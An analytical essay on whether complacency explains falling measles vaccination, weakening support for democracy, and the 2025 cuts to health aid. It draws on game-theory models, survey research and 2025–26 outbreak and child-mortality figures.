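If one person with measles infects 15 others on average when no one is immune (R = 15), the herd immunity threshold is 93.3 per cent vaccination coverage. Coverage stops rising at 92.6 per cent if parents think the vaccine is a tenth as dangerous as measles, and at 86.7 per cent if they think it is half as dangerous.

The gap is very small when parents judge the risks correctly. Measles kills one to three in every 1,000 infected children even in rich countries, and serious reactions to the vaccine are far rarer. If *r* is 0.01, which is probably much too high, coverage stops less than a tenth of a percentage point short. For coverage to stop at 84 per cent, the worldwide rate for the first dose, parents would have to consider vaccination more than half as bad as measles. Free riding by well-informed parents therefore cannot explain the large gaps in coverage.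 Either parents misjudge the risks or other burdens deter them, such as losing a day's pay and walking a long way.

In practice, parents can't calculate a lifetime chance of infection, so they judge by the cases they hear about. Vaccination removes those cases. A mother in 1950 knew children who had been badly ill with measles, but her granddaughter may never have met one, so almost any rumour about the vaccine can seem more serious to her than the disease. In Bauch and Earn's model, a scare reduces uptake more for very infectious diseases such as measles, and coverage is hard to restore even after most of the fear has gone.

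Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, modelled parents who copy one another and respond to the current number of cases. This model fitted the history of vaccine scares in England and Wales better than versions without these features. Vaccination coverage rose and fell with the number of cases, so neglect partly corrects itself, but only after children have fallen ill. They also suggested that scares could become more common as more diseases approach eradication.

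### Measles in 2025 and 2026

Measles deaths are at a record low even though the disease is resurging. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) estimates that 72,000 people died of it in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2000. But Xinhua's *Why is measles making a global comeback?* (2026) reports that nearly 10 million people caught it and that 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks, including 11 that had previously eliminated it. It puts vaccine coverage at 84 per cent for the first dose and 77 per cent for the second. First-dose coverage was 86 per cent before the pandemic, according to The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters* (2026).

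A country loses its measles elimination status when one strain keeps circulating there for 12 months. In 2016 the Americas became the first region to eliminate measles. The region lost that status after outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, regained it in 2024, and lost it again in November 2025 when Canada lost its own. A year later the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs too, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). Britain, Spain and four other countries in WHO's European region had already lost theirs that January.

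By 13 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office, had confirmed 58,213 measles cases and 82 deaths in the Americas, compared with about 15,000 cases and 29 deaths in all of 2025 (7 News Belize, *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge*, 2026). The United States had more than 5,400 cases, up from 2,289 the year before. American states reported ten deaths, but the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed six. Contagion Live reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asked the agency not to count the states' deaths. Canada has stopped the outbreak through which it lost its elimination status, so these losses are reversible.

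Measles kills mostly malnourished children in poor countries, where vaccination has been improving, so deaths can fall even while rich countries lose their elimination status. Childhood vaccination in general has held fairly steady. In 2025, 85 per cent of the world's infants completed the three-dose course against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. This was one percentage point above 2024, one below 2019, and within the narrow range where coverage has stayed since 2009, according to a UNICEF announcement carried by allAfrica (2026).

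### Complacency, distrust or distance from a clinic

The United States is a good place to look for complacency because it eliminated measles in 2000 and most families can get the vaccine easily and free. The share of kindergartners with both doses fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26, and more than three-quarters of states are now below 95 per cent, according to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026).

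Much of this fall seems to come from parents refusing vaccines. Associated Press' *US school vaccination rates inch down yet again* (2026) reported that the share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one required vaccine reached a record 4.2 per cent. The share was about 2.5 per cent in 2019–20. Medical exemptions have held steady at about 0.2 per cent for a decade, so nearly all the growth came from parents with religious or personal objections. The increase in exemptions since 2019–20 could account for at most three-fifths of the fall in measles coverage. The rest must come from children who missed doses or whose schools lack their records.

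A parent who never thinks about measles is more likely to miss an appointment than to apply for an exemption. The distinction is rough, because in some states signing a form is easier than getting to a doctor. But exemptions kept rising after the outbreak of early 2025, in which two unvaccinated children died in Texas. If forgetfulness were the main problem, news of the outbreak should have prompted many of these parents to vaccinate. During the Texas outbreak, far more parents than usual did have their babies vaccinated early, but most of them probably already trusted the vaccine.

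Most of the decline in vaccination came before Kennedy took office, since coverage was already almost as low among children who started school in 2024. His changes to federal vaccine recommendations therefore cannot explain most of it, although James Campbell of the American Academy of Pediatrics mainly blamed confusion in those recommendations over the past year or so. Kennedy was a leading opponent of vaccines before he took charge of the health agencies, and his changes may well do more damage in the next few years.

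Access to health services matters more elsewhere. Guatemala had 28,543 of the 45,262 measles cases confirmed in the Americas by mid-July 2026, and 28 of the 46 deaths. PAHO's *Public Health Risk Assessment Related to Measles* (2026) found that deaths were concentrated among indigenous people, many of them malnourished and with little access to health services. Indigenous people accounted for 22 of the region's 29 deaths in 2025 (PAHO, 2026). Living a day's journey from a clinic does not make a family complacent, though a government that could have built one nearer might be.

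Complacency probably does harm mainly by making distrust easier. In April 1955, soon after the polio vaccine came into use in America, a laboratory sold batches containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Vaccination soon resumed on a huge scale because parents were terrified of polio. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield wrongly suggested a link between the measles vaccine and autism, and coverage in England fell from about 92 per cent to 80 per cent by 2003–04. The contaminated polio vaccine thus did less lasting harm to uptake than the false claim about autism. People in 1955 also trusted doctors and governments more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the disease, but it fits Bauch and Earn's reasoning well.

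### Whether the young lost interest in democracy

Democracy spread widely between the 1970s and the early 2000s, and political scientists generally thought it safe in rich countries that had practised it for decades. In *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016), Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that it was not safe even there. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how essential it is to them to live in a democracy. About 30 per cent of Americans born since 1980 chose 10, compared with 72 per cent of those born between the world wars. The share of young Americans who called democracy a bad way to run the country also rose from 16 per cent in 1995 to 24 per cent in 2011.

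Complacency is one natural explanation, since the older group remembered fascism and the younger group had known only democracy. Mounk also blamed stagnant incomes, which would make young people disappointed rather than complacent.

Critics replied the next year. Erik Voeten pointed out that counting only the 10s exaggerates the gap, because someone who answers 9 also values democracy highly. If 70 per cent of the old and 30 per cent of the young choose 10, and everyone else chooses 8, the average is 9.4 for the old and 8.6 for the young. That is a real difference, but it does not show that the young reject democracy. Pippa Norris objected that a gap between age groups need not be a gap between generations, because people may come to value democracy more as they grow older. Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel made the same objection in a separate reply, and added that the young are more attached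 than their elders to liberal values such as equal rights.

The critics were right about the scores of 10, and the finding is weaker than it first appeared. They did not refute the rise from 16 to 24 per cent, which compares young people with young people, but that comparison rests on only two surveys in one country. Survey answers also do not show what people would do. A young person might rate democracy at 7 because they take it for granted, and still protest if a general tried to abolish it.

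### Support that rises when democracy is damaged

Christopher Claassen tested how people respond to gains and losses in *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020). He proceeded in three steps:

1. He gathered surveys from 135 countries over about thirty years. They asked about democracy in many different ways, for example whether army rule would be a good thing, so he used a statistical model that treats each answer as an imperfect sign of underlying support. This gave him a score for each country and year.
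2. He measured democracy with ratings from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to judge elections, courts, parliaments and civil liberties.
3. He tested whether a change in a country's democracy led to a change in its support for democracy.

Claassen found that, over the short run, public support for democracy fell when democracy deepened and rose when a government damaged it. Political scientists call this pattern thermostatic, because a thermostat turns the heating down as a room warms and up as it cools. The older theory held that democracy builds its own support, since people who grow up with it learn to value it.

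Claassen's finding implies that democratic decline partly corrects itself. If he is right, a government that weakens the courts makes more people value the democracy they are losing, which gives them a reason to protest or vote the government out. In a companion study the same year, he found that democracies with more public support were more likely to survive, so this rise in support would help protect them. Under the older theory, weakening the courts also weakens the public's attachment to democracy, which makes the next attack easier.

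Complacency could explain why support for democracy fell after democratic gains in Claassen's study, but resentment of new limits on what the majority can do seems a better explanation. Support fell mainly after gains in the liberal side of democracy, such as stronger courts and more protection for minorities, and much less after elections became freer. If people had relaxed because democracy seemed safe, support should have fallen after either kind of gain.

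The statistics are also in dispute. Yuehong Cassandra Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt pointed out that Claassen's analysis treated his support scores as exact, although they are estimates with wide margins of error in countries that have few surveys. When they allowed for this uncertainty, neither of his findings held up. These data are too noisy to show whether publics respond, so self-correction is plausible but unproven.

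Public resistance to attacks on democracy has succeeded in some countries and failed in others. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, crowds rushed to the parliament building, legislators voted the decree down within hours, and the constitutional court later removed him from office. In Poland, turnout in the 2023 election reached about 74 per cent, the highest since the end of communism, and voters ended eight years of rule by a party that had taken control of much of the judiciary. In Venezuela, tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that it had won the 2024 presidential election by a wide margin, but Nicolás Maduro stayed in power. By the time voters turned against him, his allies controlled the courts, the army and the body that counted the votes.

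### Who is weakening democracy

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Autocracies had 72 per cent of the world's population, partly because V-Dem classifies India, with more than a sixth of humanity, as an autocracy that holds elections. Democracy was declining in 45 countries and advancing in 19.

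Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned how large the decline is. They looked at measures that require little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little change worldwide over the preceding decade. They suggested that the experts who supply V-Dem's ratings may have become gloomier. But a government that controls television can make elections unfair and still occasionally lose one, so these measures could miss real damage.

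Most of the damage to democracy in recent decades has come from elected leaders who weakened the courts, the press and the electoral authorities to stay in office. This is capture by the few rather than complacency, but why voters allow it remains an open question. In a 2020 experiment, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom promised to do something undemocratic, such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction of participants abandoned their preferred party's candidate for this reason.

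The threat was printed in front of the participants in that experiment, so inattention cannot explain their choices. The obvious explanation is that they put party first. But they may instead have been complacent in a subtler way, accepting an undemocratic candidate because they assumed the system would survive whatever he did. Runciman worried about this kind of confidence. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask participants how much harm they expected the candidate to do. If most expected serious harm and voted for him anyway, the explanation would be party loyalty rather than complacency.

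### The aid cuts of 2025

Health aid pays for vaccines, mosquito nets, medicines and nurses in countries that cannot afford enough of them. It fell by 26.9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to the Gates Foundation. Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* (2025) mistakenly applied this figure to all development assistance. The foundation also published a projection that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025.

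The United Nations' estimate of 4.9 million deaths of children under five in 2024 comes from a different series than the Gates Foundation's figures. *With Child Deaths Projected to Rise for the First Time This Century* (Gates Foundation, 2025) explains that the foundation used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, while a group of UN agencies makes its own estimates with other methods. Comparing the UN's 4.9 million for 2024 with the institute's 4.8 million for 2025 would make a projected rise look like a fall. The UN's own figures of 4.8 million for 2023 and 4.9 million for 2024 are not comparable either, according to *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (Arab News, 2026).

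The UN's estimates for 2024 predate the cuts. In October 2026 Parrou and Kraus still had no later year to report, so the rise in 2025 remains a projection. The institute estimated how much health spending would fall and how that would affect death rates. Stephen Lim, who led the work, thought that some countries had spent 20 per cent less on health because of the cuts. If a 20 per cent cut in funding persists, his team expects 12 million additional child deaths by 2045, and 16 million if the cut is 30 per cent, according to Michigan Public (2025). A rise in deaths is easy to believe, since clinics without medicine save fewer children. Its size depends on whether governments and families replace the money, and on which services are cut first.

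A reliable count may take years. The 20 countries with the highest death rates had 44 per cent of under-five deaths in 2024 but supplied only 11 per cent of the data points behind the estimates, according to UNICEF. The United States also used to pay for many of the household surveys in poor countries but ended that programme in 2025, which made the effects of aid cuts harder to measure.

### Whether donors forgot or decided

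Aid fell by more than a quarter in a year, whereas neglect usually reduces a budget gradually. The American government froze nearly all foreign aid in January 2025, saying that much of it did not serve American interests, and by July it had closed its aid agency, USAID. In February Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. The government went ahead although its development minister resigned in protest and warned of the consequences. Germany and France also made cuts. These governments acted openly and against expert warnings, as one would expect if the cuts were deliberate.

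Some complacency may have made it easier to cut aid. In May 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied to Congress that children were dying because of the cuts. He may have believed that the gains in child survival were secure enough to withstand them, or he may have been defending a policy. His denial is consistent with either, so it is weak evidence of complacency.

Voters' ignorance was mostly about what aid cost. In a KFF poll in early 2025, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took up about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true share is about 1 per cent. Once they learned this, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid dropped from 58 to 34 per cent. There is no sign that they thought aid had already achieved its aims. Most people in rich countries believe that world poverty has been getting worse, so they are more likely to have given up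 on aid than to have become complacent because it succeeded.

Complacency better describes some of the governments that received the money. African leaders promised in 2001 to spend at least 15 per cent of their budgets on health, and most have never done so. Many are too poor or too indebted to spend much, but reliable aid also made it easier to put other things first. Nigeria's response to the American freeze fits this explanation. Within weeks, its parliament added about $200 million to the health budget to replace some of the lost money.

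A parent who skips the measles vaccine may see her own child fall ill, and a citizen who neglects democracy may lose her vote, but voters in donor countries have no similar personal loss to prompt them to restore aid. When British or American voters support a cut in health aid, the children who die live in countries such as Chad and Nigeria, and their parents cannot vote in British or American elections.
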